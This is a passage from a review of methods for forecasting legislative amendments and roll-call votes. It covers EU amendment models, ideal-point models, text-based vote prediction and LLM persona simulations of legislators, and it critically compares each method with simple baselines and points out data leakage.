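Kristof and colleagues tested the models in two ways. In the first test, they split the edits at random, using 80% for training, 10% for choosing the model's settings and 10% for the final score. Most dossiers with edits in the final 10% also had other edits in the training data.

In the second test, the researchers ordered the dossiers by the date the committee received the proposal. They trained the models on the earliest 80% of contests and scored them on the latest 10%, using only dossiers that were new to the models.

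The table shows the average cross-entropy, for which lower is better. The main baseline gives the status quo a probability equal to how often it won in past contests with the same number of competing edits, and divides the remaining probability equally among the edits in the current contest.

| Model | New edits to familiar laws, 2014–2019 | Edits to unseen laws |
|---|---|---|
| Equal chance for every outcome | 0.939 | 0.947 |
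| Baseline: past rate by number of rivals | 0.815 | 0.800 |
| Original model | 0.766 | 0.873 |
| With explicit features | 0.717 | 0.784 |
| With text | 0.705 | 0.839 |
| With explicit features and text | 0.670 | 0.759 |
| With explicit, latent and text features | 0.632 | not possible |

On familiar laws, the full model reduces the baseline's error by 22%. Its score is what a forecaster would get by always giving the actual outcome a 53% probability, compared with 44% for the baseline. For the 2009–2014 term, the reduction in error was 26%.

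The original model's measured improvement depends heavily on the baseline. The 2020 paper compared the model only with a random pick among the possible outcomes. The model's error in the table is 18% lower than that baseline's, but only 6% lower than the error of a prediction based on how often the status quo won in the past.

On unseen laws, the best model improves on the baseline by only 5%, equivalent to giving the actual outcome a 47% probability instead of 45%. The original model and the version that adds only text both do worse than the baseline. Without past edits to a dossier, the model cannot learn its latent features or estimate its inertia, so it uses the average inertia from the training data. Kristof and colleagues think the type of dossier, the kind of law and the committee in charge helped on new laws. These features added almost nothing on familiar laws, where the inertia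 score already covered them.

The researchers suggest that the legislative process may change over time, so a model fitted closely to older dossiers learns patterns that no longer hold. The sharp fall in the acceptance rate between the two terms is consistent with this. They also note that the test was harsh because the models had to predict every later dossier without learning from new outcomes. In practice, a forecaster could retrain the model after each committee vote.

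The original model may also handle competing edits poorly. In its formula, each additional competing edit lowers the probability that the status quo wins, unless the dossier's inertia is high enough to compensate. Yet members often propose competing edits because a passage is controversial, and the committee may then reject them all. Even on familiar laws, the original model did worse than the baseline when four or more edits competed, although the full model did better. The total number of edits to a dossier could help with new laws, since it tends to rise with inertia and is public before the vote, but neither paper uses it as a feature.

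The second test is much closer to what a lobbyist or journalist would need. Members propose edits before a deadline and the committee votes afterward, so a forecaster would rarely know what happened to most of a dossier's edits when predicting the rest. The 22% improvement shows that members, subjects and wording are consistently related to success within a known set of laws, but 5% is the better guide for a new law.

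### After the committee vote

An edit that succeeds in committee can still fail in negotiations with the Council. Ripoll Servent and Panning (2021), in *Engaging the disengaged?*, tracked the amendments to two files from the 2014–2019 term, giving partial credit when only part of an amendment survived. Of the 164 amendments that members proposed to a directive on landfill waste, the equivalent of 41 (25%) made it into the Parliament's report and 12 (7%) into the final law.

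The second file was a regulation on who qualifies for asylum. Of 798 amendments, 302 entered the Parliament's report and the equivalent of about 103 appeared in the negotiating text of June 2018. The talks then stalled, so none had become law by the end of the term. Ripoll Servent and Panning warn that the count of successes is too high because several groups proposed identical wording and each received credit.

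The rapporteur on the asylum file was a Social Democrat. Her group got 93 of its 112 amendments (83%) into the report, compared with about 30% for everyone else. Two groups on the Eurosceptic right got none of the 71 amendments they proposed on their own into the report. That count excludes the Italian Five Star Movement, which belonged to one of the two groups but worked with the left. Political group clearly helps predict adoption on a file like this, even though it added little to the War of Words model across all dossiers.

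The rapporteur had less success in the talks with the Council than in committee. Member states disliked the report's left-wing slant, and by June 2018 only about a third of her group's amendments were still in the text. A model trained on committee outcomes, as both War of Words models were, would have treated nearly all of the 93 amendments as adopted.

### Amendments in national parliaments

In many national parliaments, the government drafts most major bills and controls a majority, so whether an amendment is adopted usually depends on whether the government supports it. Dixon and Jones cite a study of the UK Parliament in which members outside the government proposed almost 300 amendments per bill on average, and only 3.6% succeeded. Another study, of the committees that examine bills, found a success rate of 0.6%. A model that forecasts the outcomes of these amendments therefore has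 to be more accurate than predicting that every one fails, which is right at least 96% of the time.

Counting amendments by the name on them can also credit the wrong person. Shephard and Cairney, in *The Impact of the Scottish Parliament in Amending Executive Legislation*, studied every amendment to the Scottish government's bills between 1999 and 2003. Ministers appeared to dominate, but separating substantive amendments from minor ones and tracing who first proposed each change showed that ordinary members had more influence than it first seemed. The same problem could inflate rapporteurs' skill scores if they sign changes that other members thought of first.

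Several researchers have measured how much parliaments change bills by comparing the wording that different versions share, a method called text reuse. *Legislating or rubber-stamping?* (Gava, Jaquet and Sciarini, 2020) compared about 1,700 Swiss bills from 1995 to 2015 before and after parliamentary debate. Members changed a bill more if it was subject to direct democracy, ranked high on parliament's agenda or attracted media attention. The study did not confirm the expected effects of coalition politics or election timing. These results help explain which bills parliament will rewrite, but not which member's proposal it will adopt.

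If a committee moves a paragraph, a standard text-comparison program records a large deletion and a large insertion, even if the content is unchanged. Hermansson and Cross (2016), in *Tracking Amendments to Legislation and Other Political Texts*, designed a program that recognizes such moves. A program that searches for shared wording also cannot tell whether an amendment consisting only of "delete article 5" was adopted, because the amendment contains none of the text it would remove.

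*Large Language Models for Text Reuse* (Rodilla Lázaro and Casas) applies language models to such cases in the Spanish parliament, using about 93,000 amendments from 1996 to 2019. People had coded more than 5,000 of these by hand, which let the researchers check the results. The models identify what happened to past amendments rather than forecast new ones. *Opening the black box of the Spanish legislative Process* (Palau Roqué, Casas Salleras and colleagues, 2026) covers all 117,575 amendments to government bills from 1996 to 2023, and records the party group behind each amendment and each bill's subject and committee. With reliable outcome labels, researchers could use this data to train a forecasting model on earlier parliaments and test it on later ones, a kind of test that proved much harder for the EU models.

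## Predicting individual votes from voting records and bill text

Political scientists use roll-call votes to estimate where legislators stand politically. Computer scientists have combined these votes with the text of bills to forecast future votes.

### Placing members on a line

*A Spatial Model for Legislative Roll Call Analysis* (Poole and Rosenthal, 1985) gives each legislator a fixed position on a line and estimates the positions of members and bills from votes alone. A member's position is called an ideal point because a policy at that position would suit the member best. The method finds the ordering that best explains who votes with whom. In Congress, this ordering usually runs from liberal to conservative, although the method uses no information about ideology.

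Clinton, Jackman and Rivers (2004), in *The Statistical Analysis of Roll Call Data*, derived a version of the model from a simple account of how members choose. Suppose the policy will be at position y if the yes side wins and at n if the no side wins. A member at position x dislikes each policy by the square of its distance from x. The advantage of voting yes is then

(x − n)² − (x − y)² = 2(y − n)x − (y² − n²)

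Chance also affects each vote, so the model turns this advantage into a probability. Dividing both terms on the right by the typical size of the chance factors gives the bill's discrimination, which multiplies the member's position, and its difficulty:

P(yes) = F(discrimination × position − difficulty)

The function F converts any total into a probability. Clinton and colleagues mainly used the normal bell curve. The example below uses the logistic function, which gives similar results and comes from Yano and colleagues' committee model.

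Discrimination measures how sharply a bill divides members at the two ends of the line. Members on the right are more likely to vote yes if it is positive, and members on the left if it is negative. A higher difficulty lowers every member's chance of voting yes.

In an invented example with three members, Avery is at −1, Blake is at 0.5 and Casey is at 1. A tax cut has a discrimination of 3 and a difficulty of 1. A bill to name a post office has a discrimination of 0.2 and a difficulty of −3.

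| Member | Position | Total for tax cut | Chance of yes | Total for post office | Chance of yes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avery | −1 | 3 × (−1) − 1 = −4 | 2% | 0.2 × (−1) + 3 = 2.8 | 94% |
| Blake | 0.5 | 3 × 0.5 − 1 = 0.5 | 62% | 0.2 × 0.5 + 3 = 3.1 | 96% |
| Casey | 1 | 3 × 1 − 1 = 2 | 88% | 0.2 × 1 + 3 = 3.2 | 96% |

A member's position strongly affects the predicted vote on the tax cut but barely affects the one on the post office. The tax cut's cut point, where a member has a 50% chance of supporting it, is 0.33 (difficulty divided by discrimination). Blake is close to that point, so the model is least certain about Blake's vote.

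A researcher starts with only the votes and has to estimate both the members' positions and the bills' numbers. If either set were known, estimating the other would be an ordinary regression problem. Clinton and colleagues' program therefore alternates between the two many times, and the spread of its answers shows how uncertain each estimate is. The votes do not determine the line's scale or direction, so the researcher has to set both, for example by putting the liberal senator Edward Kennedy at −1 and the conservative Jesse Helms at +1.

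### Why a good fit is not a forecast

Clinton and colleagues fitted the one-dimensional model to 444,326 House votes from 1999–2000, and it classified 89.9% of them correctly. *Partition Decomposition for Roll Call Data* (2011) reports that a model of this kind classifies more than 80% of votes correctly over the history of Congress.

Poole and Rosenthal (1990), in *Patterns of Congressional Voting*, found that members' positions were very stable over time in the modern era. *Messaging, policy and "credible" votes* (2022) found that members voted in much the same way whether or not a vote had a credible chance of changing policy.

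However, the program estimated each bill's discrimination and difficulty from the same votes it then classified. It has no such estimates for a bill that nobody has voted on. Avery's position at −1 and Casey's at 1 suggest that they will often disagree, but not which of them will support the next bill, or whether both will. The model therefore cannot forecast a whole roll call, though it can fill in the votes of absent members once others have voted.

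An ideal point also reflects more than personal belief. In May 2001, Senator James Jeffords left the Republican Party, which gave the Democrats control of the Senate. Clinton and colleagues estimated every senator's ideal point before and after the switch. Jeffords moved to the left, as expected, but the Democratic leader, Tom Daschle, moved from about the 10th most liberal senator to about the 41st when he became majority leader. This single case suggests that a change of control can make old estimates misleading even for members who stay in the same party.

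### Estimating a bill's position from its words

Gerrish and Blei (2011), in *Predicting Legislative Roll Calls from Text*, predicted a new bill's discrimination and difficulty from its text. They collected 1.8 million House and Senate votes on 4,447 bills and resolutions from the 106th to 111th Congresses (1999–2010), leaving out votes on amendments.

The simpler method first fits an ideal-point model to past votes, which gives each bill two numbers. It then uses ridge regression, which penalizes large weights, to predict those numbers from counts of words and short phrases in the bill. The other method groups words that tend to occur together into 64 topics and learns how each topic affects the two numbers. A topic with the words "people", "month" and "recognize" marked ceremonial bills that nearly everyone supported. One with "care", "coverage" and "hospital" marked bills that appealed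 to Democrats.

Gerrish and Blei divided the bills of each Congress into six groups and predicted the votes on each group after training on the other five. The topic model got 89% of votes right and ridge regression 90%. Always predicting "yes" would have been right 85% of the time, partly because leaders seldom bring up bills they expect to fail. Ridge regression therefore made about a third fewer errors than always predicting "yes".

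In a stricter test, models trained on the first months of a Congress predicted votes in the next three months. Accuracy fell slightly, to 87% for the topic model and 88% for ridge regression. The models correctly predicted 31,000 to 55,000 more votes than the baseline, a gain of roughly two to three percentage points. Even in this test, the same party leaders were usually in charge during the training and test months.

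*An Embedding Model for Predicting Roll-Call Votes* (Kraft, Jain and Rush, 2016) used votes on 4,067 bills from the same six Congresses. Its model averages the vectors of the words in a bill and converts the result into a list of ten numbers. It also learns a list of ten numbers for each member from past votes. It combines the two lists in the same way that the EU amendment model combines its latent features, and a higher total means a greater chance of a yes vote.

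Ten numbers can capture disagreements that do not follow the left–right line. In the 110th Congress, the word "enterprise" separated the parties, because Republicans were keener on pro-business bills, while "science" divided members within each party. The libertarian Republican Ron Paul opposed both business subsidies and science funding, a combination that a single line represents poorly.

Kraft and colleagues' model predicted 90.6% of votes correctly when the bills of each Congress were split into five groups, compared with 84.5% for always predicting "yes". They described this as an improvement on the 89% reached by Gerrish and Blei's topic model. But Gerrish and Blei's ridge regression had already reached 90%, so the improvement over their work was only about 0.6 percentage points.

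A version of Kraft and colleagues' model with one number per member scored 83.1%, below the baseline. They took this as evidence that most of their gain came from using several dimensions. But the comparison is unfair to ideal points because their formula has no separate term for difficulty. With one number per member, it cannot predict both that members at opposite ends of the scale will support a popular bill and that they will split over a tax cut. Gerrish and Blei's one-dimensional model includes difficulty and does much better.

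### Testing on a later Congress

Kornilova, Argyle and Eidelman, who also built the state-level models of floor action, examined in *Party Matters* (2018) whether these methods still work on later Congresses. They trained on 685,091 votes from 2005–2012 and tested on about 290,000 votes from two later Congresses. They excluded bills on which less than 1% of members voted no, about 42% of the total, which makes their task harder than those in the earlier studies and their accuracy figures lower.

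They also gave their model the parties of each bill's sponsors. It makes a Republican and a Democratic version of the bill's word vectors and combines them in proportion to each party's share of the sponsors. The same words can then affect the predicted votes differently depending on who sponsored the bill.

| Information used | Accuracy, 2005–2012 (cross-validation) | Accuracy, 2013–2014 | Accuracy, 2015–2016 |
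|---|---|---|---|
| Always "yes" | 68.3% | 65.9% | 61.1% |
| Text only | 81.1% | 77.6% | 69.8% |
| Sponsors' parties only | 80.9% | 82.3% | 67.1% |
| Text and sponsors' parties | 86.0% | 82.7% | 71.9% |
| The same, with a network that reads phrases | 86.2% | 83.6% | 71.0% |

The text rows use short official summaries of the bills. A model that used the full text instead, and was not given the sponsors' parties, predicted 57.9% of the 2015–2016 votes correctly, a lower share than always predicting "yes" would have.

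Kornilova and colleagues attribute the weaker results on later Congresses to changes in which party controls the agenda. About 75% of the bills that reach a vote have a sponsor from the party in power. A model trained on votes from a period of Democratic control is therefore trained mostly on Democratic health bills, and it learns that Democrats vote for bills about health. When Republicans take over and bring up their own health bills, the same words lead the model to wrong predictions.

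Another likely cause of the drop in 2015–2016 is that conservative House Republicans in the Freedom Caucus rebelled against their own leaders and helped force out the Speaker, John Boehner. The training data had also ended more than two years earlier. The test was slightly easier than it should have been because it excluded newcomers, who had no voting record from the training years.

### The party-line rule

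None of these three papers reports the accuracy of simply predicting that members will vote with their party. Gerrish and Blei tried a separate word-based model for each party, but it ran into memory limits and did worse than always predicting "yes".

A party-line rule that gives each member the vote cast by most of their party requires knowing the result, so it is a fair comparison only for models that were also given the votes. A forecaster needs a rule that works before the vote, such as "members support their own party's bills and oppose the other party's". Kornilova and colleagues' model that uses only the sponsors' parties is close to this, though it also learns how each member usually responds.

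In 2013–2014, that model alone achieved 93% of the best model's gain over always predicting "yes", and the text added 1.3 percentage points. In 2015–2016, it achieved 56% of the gain, and the text added 4.8 points. The text therefore helped more when party predicted votes less well, but the combined forecast was much less accurate in that period.

Two bills that Gerrish and Blei discuss show the same limits, even though the votes on both were in their topic model's training data. On the Affordable Care Act, 276 of 311 Democrats voted yes and all 217 Republicans voted no. The model classified 93.8% of these votes correctly. Predicting that everyone would vote with their party's majority would have been right for 493 of the 528 votes, or 93.4%, about two fewer than the model.

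The NASA Authorization Act of 2010 divided both parties in the House, where 185 of 249 Democrats and 119 of 173 Republicans supported it. The model predicted 72% of members' votes correctly, the same share as always predicting "yes" or using the party rule, since most members of both parties voted yes. The model also barely improved on the party rule when the parties opposed each other.

Party polarization in modern Congresses helps explain this. *Euclidean Ideal Point Estimation From Roll-Call Data via Distance-Based Bipartite Network Models* (2025) analyzed 1,225 votes from the 2023–2024 House, in which the most conservative Democrat was to the left of the most moderate Republican. If a bill's cut point falls in the gap between the parties, an ideal-point model predicts a party-line vote. The model can beat the party rule only when the cut point falls within one party and the members who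 break with their party are mostly those closest to the other party.

Some revolts come from the ideological extremes instead. Conservative Republicans may oppose a spending deal because it costs too much, and left-wing Democrats because it does too little. The 2025 paper simulated a similar case, in which a small faction from each party joined forces against the majority of both. Standard models obscured the alliance, while a method that places members and bills by distance kept the two factions close together. *ℓ0-Regularized Item Response Theory Model for Robust Ideal Point Estimation* (2025) accounts for protest votes when estimating members' positions, using House votes from 2019–2022. *Uncertainty-Aware Ideal Point Estimation via Variational EM with Pólya-Gamma identity* (2026) calculates both positions and their uncertainty faster. All three methods describe past votes better or faster,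 but they can't place a bill until members have voted on it.

Members may also depart from their usual position on some subjects. Gerrish and Blei's later paper, *The Issue-Adjusted Ideal Point Model* (2012), lets a member's position vary by issue. In one of its examples, the ordinary model misclassified 31 of 408 votes on a bill. Kraft and colleagues point out that the adjusted model cannot forecast votes on new bills.

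de Marchi, Dorsey and Ensley (2020), in *Policy and the structure of roll call voting in the US house*, argue that the left–right line gets too much credit, because the content of a bill predicts House votes much better than members' ideology scores do. Kornilova and colleagues' results suggest that a forecaster who relies on content also has to work out how its meaning changes from one Congress to the next.

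### Close votes

A model that predicts individual votes with 90% accuracy can still get the outcome wrong when a handful of members decide it. Clinton and colleagues' model misclassified an average of about 42 votes per roll call, even though it was fitted to those same votes. Some of these errors cancel out, since a wrongly predicted yes offsets a wrongly predicted no, but 42 errors are still a lot when the margin is five or ten votes.

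*Mathematical Modeling, Analysis and Simulation Utilizing Machine Learning Tools* validated its climate model on one bill, the American Clean Energy and Security Act of 2009, and the model came within 5% of the actual result. A small average error can still be too large to predict whether a close bill passes. The House passed this one by 219 votes to 212. Five percent of 219 is about 11 votes, and four members changing sides would have defeated the bill.

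Gerrish and Blei, Kraft and colleagues, and Kornilova and colleagues do not report accuracy on close votes separately. The nearest evidence is the F1 score of 0.645 that Kraft and colleagues report for no votes, which are less common than yes votes. An F1 score combines the share of actual no votes that the model predicted correctly with the share of its "no" predictions that were correct, and a perfect score is 1.0. Together with the model's overall accuracy, this score implies that the model correctly predicted only a little more than half of the no votes.

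Even a good estimate of everyone's position can leave the decisive member unknown. Clinton and colleagues ranked the senators of 1999–2000 from left to right and calculated who was likely to hold key places in the ranking. Susan Collins had a 98% chance of being the 50th senator, in the middle of the chamber. The 60th place, whose holder can decide whether debate ends, had 13 candidates. Ted Stevens was the most likely at 41%, followed by John Warner at 26%. The 33rd place, whose holder can decide whether a presidential veto survives, had 22 candidates, none with more than a 12% chance.

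The model estimated these two key positions on the line quite precisely because many senators were bunched around them, but the bunching also made it hard to tell which senator was decisive. Clinton and colleagues note that this matters for lobbyists, who need to know which senator to approach.

### Donations, speeches and social ties

Campaign contributions can help predict the votes of members of Congress who have no voting record. Bonica, a political scientist at Stanford, found that forecasts based on the money candidates raised before taking office were as accurate as a model fitted to their votes in their first two years. Bonica also found that contributions can distinguish between members of the same party, which a party-line rule cannot do.

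Patil, Myer and colleagues (2019), in *Roll Call Vote Prediction with Knowledge Augmented Models*, tried to predict how politicians without a voting record, such as first-time candidates, would vote. They found that adding facts from a structured database made predictions more accurate than adding news text, by 4.2 percentage points.

*Measuring the Impact of Campaign Finance on Congressional Voting* (Lalisse, 2022) combined campaign contributions with bill text and predicted more than 90% of votes correctly. For comparison, always predicting "yes" was right for about 85% of the votes that Gerrish and Blei collected. Information about which interests funded a member's campaigns helped predict votes in both chambers, even when the model had other information, such as party. However, donors tend to support candidates who already agree with them, so contributions can predict votes without influencing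 them.

The model in *Text-Based Ideal Points* (2020) estimates politicians' positions from political texts alone. However, *Estimating Consensus Ideal Points Using Multi-Source Data* (2026) notes that positions estimated from campaign platforms can differ greatly from those based on roll calls, and that the public sees relatively little of the setting in which members vote. A platform may therefore be a better guide to how a candidate wants to appear than to how they will vote.

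*Neural Ideal Point Estimation Network* (2019) combines bill text and ideal points with an estimated "trust network", in which one member's vote affects another's. The model attributes each vote partly to the member's own position and partly to the network, although members who share opinions could produce the same voting pattern without any influence between them.

### A framework for five countries

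Mizrahi, Berkovitz and colleagues (2025), in *Framework of Voting Prediction of Parliament Members*, collected millions of votes from Canada, Israel, Tunisia, the United Kingdom and the United States. Their features include each member's name, party and seniority, whether the party belongs to the governing side, and in most countries a numerical summary of the bill's text. They trained on earlier votes and tested on later ones, which is the right kind of split. For the United States, the test began in 2023. Gradient boosted trees, the method that Nay also used, did best in every country:

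- Israel: 85.2%
- United States: 80.8%
- United Kingdom: 80.3%
- Canada: 79.8%
- Tunisia: 78.3%

Mizrahi and colleagues don't compare these figures with a baseline, such as always predicting the most common vote or predicting that members vote with their party. In parliaments with strong party discipline, the party-line rule could well score higher. They also don't report how often members voted yes, so readers can't calculate how well predicting the most common vote would do.

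The paper gives enough detail to check its forecasts for whole bills, which were made by adding up the predicted votes. For the United States, the model was right on 250 of 302 bills, or 83%. The paper's table of passed and rejected bills is ambiguous, but on either reading at least 250 of the 302 passed, so predicting that every bill would pass would have been at least as accurate.

The results for Israel, Tunisia and the United Kingdom look much stronger. The model was right on 83% to 84% of bills, whereas always guessing the more common outcome would have been right on at most 65%. For Canada, the model is slightly better than always guessing the more common outcome on one reading of the table and much worse on the other.

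Leakage may have inflated all of these results. The final data set includes the total votes for and against each proposal, and Mizrahi and colleagues do not say that they removed these totals before training. The description of the UK data also contains errors. It gives the number of votes as about 274,000 in one place and 868,000 in another, and it puts the start of the test period in August 2026, after the paper came out.

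The framework was especially unreliable when members broke with their party. In the United States, it was poor at distinguishing Republicans who would vote for a measure from those who would vote against it. In Canada, it sometimes got whole parties' positions wrong. When a bill to exempt farming from the federal carbon tax came up in January 2024, it wrongly predicted that the Conservatives would oppose the exemption and the Liberals would support it, even though the Conservatives were campaigning to abolish the tax.

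## Language models that simulate legislators or forecast bills

The voting models described so far need large numbers of past votes to learn from. A large language model can attempt the same forecasts without that training, because the text it learned from already includes a great deal about politicians, parties and policy. Researchers usually work in four steps:

1. They write a description of one legislator, known as a persona, with facts such as party, country and biography.
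2. They add a description of the proposal.
3. They instruct the model to answer as that legislator: for, against or abstain.
4. They repeat this for every legislator and add up the answers.

### The European Parliament, member by member

*Persona-driven Simulation of Voting Behavior in the European Parliament* (Kreutner, Lutz and Strohmaier, 2025) simulates 47 votes that the Parliament held in 2024. The data include 27,770 individual votes by 710 members. The sample includes only votes that had an official press release and their own debate, which excludes several votes on migration and asylum that shared a joint debate.

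The best persona listed only the member's name, gender, age, birthplace, country, national party and political group in the Parliament. Using a summary of each member's Wikipedia article slightly lowered the scores of the larger models.

Describing the proposals was harder. Titles often explain little (one is just "Driving licences"), the legal texts were too long for the models, and official summaries tend to mention only the benefits. Kreutner and colleagues instead used the speeches in which each political group's representative explains the group's position before the vote. They machine-translated the speeches, shuffled them, and removed the names of politicians, parties and groups, so the models received arguments on both sides without labels showing which group had made them.

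The team tested a large and a small version of both Llama, from the US company Meta, and Qwen, from the Chinese company Alibaba. They ran each prompt three times, and all three answers agreed in 87% of cases.

Members voted "for" 77% of the time, voted "against" 17% and abstained 6%. Because the votes were uneven, the researchers used weighted F1, which averages the F1 scores for the three answers, weighted by how often members gave each one. Always predicting "for" scores 0.666. The larger Llama scored 0.793 when it wrote out its reasoning before answering, and the larger Qwen scored 0.789. The best scores for the smaller versions were 0.728 and 0.712.

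Kreutner and colleagues also built a tougher baseline. They trained a simpler program on 15,389 speeches from 2021–2023 to predict whether a speaker would vote for or against a proposal. They then applied it to each group's spokesperson and assigned the predicted position to the whole group. This party-line rule, which a forecaster could use before a vote, scored 0.762.

| Political group, roughly left to right | Always "for" | Spokesperson's speech | Simulated members |
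|---|---|---|---|
| The Left | 0.521 | 0.615 | 0.711 |
| Greens/EFA | 0.768 | 0.860 | 0.867 |
| Socialists and Democrats | 0.909 | 0.903 | 0.924 |
| Renew Europe (liberals) | 0.901 | 0.892 | 0.900 |
| European People's Party | 0.762 | 0.823 | 0.804 |
| European Conservatives and Reformists | 0.283 | 0.536 | 0.592 |
| Identity and Democracy (far right) | 0.135 | 0.454 | 0.529 |
| No group | 0.413 | 0.413 | 0.596 |
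| All members | 0.666 | 0.762 | 0.793 |

The simulation did worst on the two right-wing groups (Conservatives and Reformists, Identity and Democracy), but it also improved most there over the baseline of always predicting "for". The baseline scores imply that Identity and Democracy members voted "for" only about 30% of the time, compared with about 94% for the Socialists and Democrats. The simulation's high score for the Socialists and Democrats is therefore mostly due to how easy their votes are to predict.

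The simulation improves only slightly on the speech baseline, and part of the improvement comes from members without a group. These members have no spokesperson, so the baseline predicts that they all vote "for". For the European People's Party, the baseline did better than the simulation.

Kreutner and colleagues also found that each group's majority position matched that of its simulated members 86% of the time. Among the errors, the model predicted that the Left would support a new aid fund for Ukraine and that the Conservatives and Reformists would support energy standards for buildings. Each group opposed the proposal it was predicted to support.

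The larger Llama model almost never predicted an abstention. Kreutner and colleagues point out that opposition groups sometimes abstain for tactical reasons, and that members may abstain when their national party and European group disagree. A simulated member faces no penalty for defying either one. Simulated members disagreed within their groups nearly as often as real members do, but the model was poor at identifying which members of centrist groups would rebel. It also predicted too many "for" votes overall, so its totals overstate support.

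### A simulated US House

*Political Actor Agent* (Li, Gong and Jiang, 2024) simulated votes by 432 House members in the 117th and 118th Congresses. Each member's persona includes their committees, education, sponsored bills and a sample of 20 past votes, as well as their district's income and population. The language model assesses each bill by what the member thinks is good policy, what constituents want and what party leaders want, then combines these assessments into one vote.

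The system first predicts the votes of the simulated leaders, who include the Speaker, the Republican and Democratic leaders, the chair of the relevant committee and members of caucuses connected with the bill. It then adds those predicted votes to the prompts for everyone else.

With GPT-4o-mini, a small model from OpenAI, the system predicted 91.8% of votes correctly. Li and colleagues compared it with five trained models, splitting the votes by date. The best trained model reached 86.5% after training on the first 20% of the votes and 91.7% after training on the first 60%. The language model scored 92.1% in the second test, so its advantage nearly disappeared when the other models had more data. With Llama 3 instead of GPT-4o-mini, the system scored 85.9% in the first test, slightly below the best trained model.

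Li and colleagues suggest that the method suits newly elected members, who have short voting records. But accuracy fell to 83.4% when they removed past votes from the personas, so forecasts for someone with no record would probably be much weaker. Accuracy fell to 80.7% when they removed the stage in which leaders vote first. Removing information about a member's district reduced accuracy by less than one point, even though constituents' wishes are one of the three angles.

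The study does not compare the system with a party-line rule. It also simulates only floor votes, the last stage of lawmaking, so it cannot forecast which bills will die in committee, as many do. *PoliticalSim* (Onami, Takayanagi and colleagues, 2026) criticizes the study for leaving out committee work, amendments, and negotiations with officials and interest groups.

### Votes predicted from a member's own speech

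*Benchmarking Gender and Political Bias in Large Language Models* (Yang, Han and Baldwin, 2025) links about 22,000 speeches to 969 roll-call votes in the European Parliament. *ParlAI Vote* (Lin, Mao and colleagues, 2025) describes a website, built on this collection, where users can compare real and predicted votes. Users can also change a speaker's gender or political group to see whether the prediction changes, and read the model's explanation.

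This task is easier than Kreutner and colleagues' because the model receives a speech by the member whose vote it has to predict. Speakers often make their position clear, so the test measures reading comprehension more than forecasting. On a test set with equal numbers of "for" and "against" votes, GPT-4o predicted 84.2% of votes correctly. Predicting each political group's most common vote gave 65.3% accuracy. Assuming that each member voted with their group's actual majority on the same vote, which a forecaster could not know in advance, gave 88.3%.

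When Yang and colleagues removed the speech, GPT-4o's accuracy fell to 50.4%. They took this as evidence that the models do not simply rely on learned associations with gender or political groups. However, the shortened prompt contained only the topic and the member's gender, so the model could not distinguish a Green from a conservative. A prompt with the political group but no speech would have been a better test.

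When GPT-4o was not given a member's political group, it was least accurate for the Greens (66%) and the Left (75%), and most accurate for Renew and the Socialists and Democrats (both about 88%). It scored 86% for Identity and Democracy, the group that the persona simulation predicted worst. One likely reason is that far-right members state their opposition plainly in their speeches, whereas the persona simulation has to infer it. Lin and colleagues write that accuracy dropped most for the two right-wing groups, but these GPT-4o figures do not fit that description.

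Lin and colleagues examined the explanations that accompanied wrong predictions for right-wing members and found three common errors:

- The models treated certain words as signals, such as "climate" for support and "national sovereignty" for opposition, even when the speaker was arguing the other way.
- They interpreted criticism of a proposal as a wish to improve it, when the speaker wanted to reject it.
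- When the evidence was unclear, they predicted "for".

Yang and colleagues found that GPT-4o also missed sarcasm. It predicted support from a member who said "Of course, the Commission never makes mistakes" and then voted against.

Details that should not matter also affected the predictions. Labeling every speaker as a woman lowered Mistral Large's accuracy from 75.4% to 70.6% but barely changed GPT-4o's. Machine translation of the speeches reduced GPT-4o's accuracy to between 76% and 78%. Kreutner and colleagues used translated speeches, which may have lowered their scores too.

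### Party lines and reasoning about interests

A simulation can predict a vote correctly by inferring what the member would want, by using the party's voting pattern, or by reproducing a result that was in the model's training data. Only the first would help much with a new issue on which the parties have not yet taken a position.

Much of the evidence suggests that these models predict votes mainly from party. Kreutner and colleagues gave the smaller Llama different amounts of information about each member. With only the name, it scored 0.681, barely better than always predicting "for". Adding the national party raised the score to 0.722, and adding every other fact in the persona raised it only to 0.728.

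The researchers also had a language model rewrite the debate speeches to argue the opposite side. Human annotators checked one rewritten speech per proposal and judged that 43 of the 47 had changed sides. Yet the larger Llama's score fell only from 0.772 to 0.753 (both without written reasoning). If its predictions depended mainly on the arguments, reversing them should have lowered the score far more. But the reversed speeches also reduced the model's tendency to predict too many "for" votes, which may have offset part of the drop.

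The reversal led simulated members of the Left and the two right-wing groups to change their votes much more often than those of the centrist groups, who mostly kept theirs. A persona therefore does not reliably keep a simulated member's views stable, especially when those views differ from the answers the model gives without a persona.

In *Graph-Augmented LLMs for Swiss MP Ideology Prediction*, Yuan, Salamanca and colleagues (2026) tested whether a language model could estimate members' ideal points. They calculated scores for 225 members of the lower house of the Swiss parliament from a sample of 1,000 votes in 2015–2019. They then asked language models to place each member on a scale from 0 (right) to 10 (left).

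| Method | Average error, in points |
|---|---|
| Same score for everyone | 2.29 |
| GPT-5 with name, party and party bloc | 0.75 |
| GPT-5 with three examples | 0.61 |
| Three examples plus a summary of committees and other affiliations | 0.58 |
| Each party's average score | 0.30 |

The party average is much more accurate than GPT-5, even when GPT-5 has the extra information. This comparison somewhat favors the party average, because the researchers calculated it from the same scores they wanted to predict. An analyst could still use averages from an earlier term. The prompt also told the models not to rely only on party labels, which may have made their estimates worse.

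Yuan and colleagues found that GPT-5 placed Social Democrats too far to the right. It gave one member a score of 6.5, although that member's votes implied 9.0. Adding information about affiliations raised the estimate to 7.1.

Some evidence suggests that written reasoning helps. In the European Parliament study, it raised the larger Llama's score from 0.772 to 0.793. But Kreutner and colleagues warn that a sensible-sounding explanation does not show how the model arrived at its answer. For example, Li and colleagues illustrate their system with a Republican's predicted vote for a coin honoring the Marine Corps. The explanation mentions respect for the military, local veterans and support from party leaders, any of which could have been enough to predict a "yes".

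Invented bills offer a way to study reasoning without the risk that a model remembers the result. Onami and colleagues use 100 fictional bills in simulated parliaments modeled on seven countries. Members can support a bill at its original size (a scale of 1), shrink it or expand it. For members elected by a district, the payoff is

payoff = scale × (0.7 × local effect + 0.3 × party position) − 0.5 × scale²

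The party position is +1 for support and −1 for opposition. If a bill has a local effect of 1.5 but the member's party opposes it, the part in parentheses is 0.75, and the member does best with a bill at 75% of its original size. If party and district had equal weight, the best size would be 25%. Onami and colleagues acknowledge that the weights are assumptions. A simulation like this can test whether language models behave as a political theory predicts, but its forecasts can't be checked against real votes because the bills are fictional.

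### Results the model may have seen

As with GPT-4o's forecasts for old bills, a correct answer may come from memory. Splitting the votes by date does not prevent this leakage if the model's training ended after the test votes.

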